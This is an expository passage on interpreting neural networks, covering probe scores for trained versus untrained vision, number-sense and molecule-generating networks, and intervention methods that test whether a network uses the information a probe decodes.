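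An untrained network can even rank above a trained one. 3D Shapes is a set of computer-drawn pictures of one object against a plain background, with variables such as size, orientation and colour. On these pictures, probes on trained and untrained DINOv3 both reached an R² of 0.96, and they also tied on combinations of values that were absent from the training pictures. But the variables explained 67 percent of the variance in the untrained features and only 11 percent in the trained ones. For CLIP, they explained 90 percent in the untrained features and 15 percent in the trained ones.

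The reason seems to be that the pictures are simple. Little changes from one picture to the next except the listed variables, which explain 84 percent of the variance in the raw pixels. A random network that stays close to its input keeps that share. A trained encoder also responds to properties that matter for other images, and these account for much of its variance.

On 3D Shapes, the result also depends on how the researcher codes the variables. With the same networks and pictures, the untrained DINOv3 scores 0.56 higher than the trained one on R²_rev when colour is coded as a point on a circle, but 0.08 lower when colour is coded as a number from 0 to 1. Changing the coding reversed which network scored higher in two of the six pairs of transformer and benchmark, so a study needs to state the coding along with the score.

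On photographs, the trained networks score higher on every measure. Kutluozen and colleagues used 20,000 celebrity portraits labelled for 40 yes-or-no facial attributes. The probe R² was 0.39 for trained DINOv3 and 0.07 for untrained copies, and R²_rev was 28 percent of its ceiling for the trained network and 7 percent for the untrained copies. Together with the 3D Shapes results, this suggests that a tie on simple drawings is a poor guide to what training contributes on natural images.

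### Number-selective units without training

The same problem arose with single units, rather than probes, in research on the number sense, the ability to judge roughly how many objects are in view. A number-selective unit responds most strongly to one number of dots and less to higher or lower numbers, as some neurons in monkeys do. Researchers found such units in a network trained to recognise objects, and Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) later reported them in an untrained AlexNet in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*.

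Jang and colleagues made their untrained network by shuffling the weights of a trained AlexNet within each convolutional layer. Shuffling destroys the arrangement of the filters but keeps the trained weight values, including any that are unusually large, so this baseline differs slightly from a network with freshly drawn weights.

In *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu repeated an experiment by Nasr and colleagues on a network with freshly initialized weights, testing the 37,632 units in its last convolutional layer. The 336 test pictures showed 16 different numbers of dots between 1 and 30 in three styles, with seven pictures for each number and style. In one style the dots varied freely in size and spacing, another kept their total area and density constant, and a third used other shapes spread over an equal area. A unit counted as number-selective if its response varied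 significantly with number (p < 0.01) but showed no significant effect of style and no interaction between number and style.

By this definition, 9.6 percent of units in the trained network and 12.8 percent in the untrained one were number-selective. Zhang and Wu concluded that these units were an artefact of having too few pictures, although the comparison alone would suggest that learning to recognise objects contributes nothing to number selectivity. With 20 pictures per combination, the trained network's share fell to about 2 percent, and with 80 it reached zero. The untrained network's share also fell rapidly.

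But chance alone cannot explain the original figures. If the test's statistical assumptions hold, a unit that ignores number has a 1 percent probability of passing the number test, whether there are 7 pictures per combination or 100, so chance accounts for only about one of the 12.8 points. The requirement of no style effect is a more likely explanation, because a unit meets it whenever the test fails to detect an effect, which is common with small samples. With more pictures, even slight effects of dot size or spacing become significant and disqualify the unit. If so, many units in both networks did respond to number, but also to the dots' appearance.

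Random weights can easily produce a response that peaks at a particular number. Suppose one unit's activation is √n, where n is the number of dots, and another's is 30 − n. If a unit in the next layer adds eight times the first to the second, its activation is 8√n + 30 − n, which peaks at n = 16. The rising unit might follow the total length of the dots' outlines rather than their number. *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization* describes a more favourable interpretation of number selectivity in an untrained AlexNet, in which repeated convolution and pooling can even out continuous properties of the picture.

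More varied pictures help to decide between these interpretations. *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity* used photorealistic synthetic scenes in which both the objects and the surroundings changed. Networks trained to recognise objects still encoded number in their patterns of activity. Untrained networks failed to distinguish the numbers and seemed to encode low-level statistics of the scene. Untrained networks therefore appeared to match trained ones on dot patterns partly because number is hard to separate from simple image statistics in those pictures.

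Training a network on number doesn't guarantee a general code for number either. Zhang and Wu trained the same architecture to report the number of dots, and it was correct on 95.6 percent of new pictures of the same kind. About 60 percent of its units stayed number-selective even with 100 pictures per combination. But when the objects varied 50 percent more in size than in training, accuracy ranged from 95 percent for one object to 36 percent for 30. A trained network can therefore clearly outperform an untrained one and still have learned something narrower than number.

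### Molecules from an untrained graph network

The clearest case of equal probe scores comes from chemistry. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2026) studied SynFlowNet, a network that builds molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients and known reactions. Its training rewarded molecules with a high QED, a score that uses several chemical properties to estimate how much a molecule resembles a drug.

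The network represents a molecule as a graph of atoms joined by bonds and summarises it in 256 numbers. A S and colleagues fitted linear probes to the summaries of 32,054 molecules to predict eleven properties, including size, flexibility, drug-likeness (QED) and the presence of halogen atoms. They then repeated the procedure on the same molecules, using the same architecture with random weights.

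The untrained network scored within 0.036 of the trained one on every property. Training helped most with flexibility. For QED, the R² was 0.586 with training and 0.581 without. Molecular size was slightly easier to read from the untrained network.

Some of these ties occur because the scores are already near the maximum. The trained network's R² for size, for example, was 0.996. This doesn't explain the tie for QED. The QED score is also close to the 0.61 that A S and colleagues obtained by probing standard chemical descriptors without a neural network. The descriptors and the atom features contain much the same information, and QED combines it in nonlinear ways that a linear probe cannot fully reproduce.

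This null result has some gaps. A S and colleagues drew only one set of random weights, so they could not measure variation between untrained networks. They also compared the trained and untrained networks only on a random split of the molecules into training and test sets. They tested only the trained network on a stricter split, in which no test molecule shared its scaffold (the core of rings and the links between them) with a training molecule. The trained network's scores hardly changed. Their random-label control scored at chance, as it had to, because they shuffled the labels of individual molecules. A control that assigned one random label to all molecules with the same scaffold would show how well the probes can memorise.

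Even if the trained and untrained networks scored equally on all these tests, it would not follow that training taught the network nothing about the property being probed. The trained SynFlowNet produces synthesizable molecules with high QED, and the untrained one cannot. The network therefore learned a good deal about how to obtain a high QED during training, yet the probe's R² for QED rose by only 0.005. A S and colleagues conclude that this kind of probe cannot detect what training achieved.

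### Availability and use

Training can teach a network to use a variable without making that variable easier for a probe to decode. Norton's Pong agents learned to win most of their points with frozen random encoders, and a probe on those encoders would score the same before and after training.

A variable can also be easy to read and have no effect. Replacing all the weights after the probed layer of a trained network with random ones leaves that layer's activations unchanged, along with every probe score, selectivity and description length computed from them. But it destroys whatever the later layers had learned to do with the variable. A measurement of one layer's activations alone therefore cannot establish whether the network uses what the probe finds there.

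To test whether a model uses the information a probe decodes, a researcher has to change the activations at the probed layer and leave the input alone. If the researcher instead moves the ball in a video and the output changes, the model responds to the ball somehow, but the information may have reached the output through activations that the probe didn't read.

For a linear probe x̂ = w·h + b, the smallest change that sets its estimate to a chosen value t is

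h′ = h + (t − x̂) w / |w|².

The researcher runs the later layers on h′ and checks whether the output changes as it would if the variable had the value t. Pushes of the same length in random directions serve as a comparison, since any large disturbance may alter the output. Kneifl and colleagues' steering of rolling balls was an experiment of this type.

A failed push is weaker evidence, because the probe's direction may differ from how the activations normally change with the variable. Suppose a layer has two units, h₁ = x + n and h₂ = n, where n is unrelated to x. The probe h₁ − h₂ reads x perfectly. To raise its estimate by 1, the formula adds 0.5 to h₁ and subtracts 0.5 from h₂. If the next layer computes h₁ + h₂, this push leaves the sum unchanged, although a real increase of 1 in x would raise it by 1. Copying both activations from an input with a different x and the same n would reveal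 that the next layer depends on x.

In *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023) trained a network that had already learned to recognise objects to name the number of dots, from 1 to 9. Accuracy rose from 13.1 percent, close to guessing, to 99.6 percent. Only 2.9 percent of the last-layer units that had been number-selective before this training kept their preferred number.

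Mistry and colleagues switched off the last-layer units that had kept their number preference, and the trained network did no worse. Accuracy dropped sharply when they instead switched off all the other units in that layer. The number code present at the start was therefore not essential to the trained network. However, the two conditions removed very different numbers of units, so switching off an equally large random group would be a fairer comparison. The initial code also came from training on objects, not from random weights, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a code that exists before any training.

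In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, Nasr and Nieder (2021) took a network trained only on objects and removed units that responded most strongly to pictures with no dots. The network became specifically worse at judging zero. But a network trained on objects has no output for number, so judging number requires an added readout. The result may therefore show only that the readout depended on those units, not that the network uses them to recognise objects.

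An intervention also has to be tested for its effect on the network's behaviour. A S and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each summary of a molecule as a small set of active features. They switched off one feature at a time, converted the result back into a summary and applied their probes again. For the larger changes, the property associated with the feature was disrupted 8 to 23 times as much as the average for the other properties. This shows which features the probes depend on, but SynFlowNet never built a molecule from the altered summaries.

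A S and colleagues could not test whether SynFlowNet uses information about QED because the trained weights no longer exist. Someone who retrained the network could shift its internal representations of unfinished molecules towards a higher predicted QED and record whether it chose different reactions or stopped earlier. A consistent change in behaviour, larger than random shifts produce, would be evidence that the network uses this information, even if QED were just as easy to predict from an untrained copy's representations.
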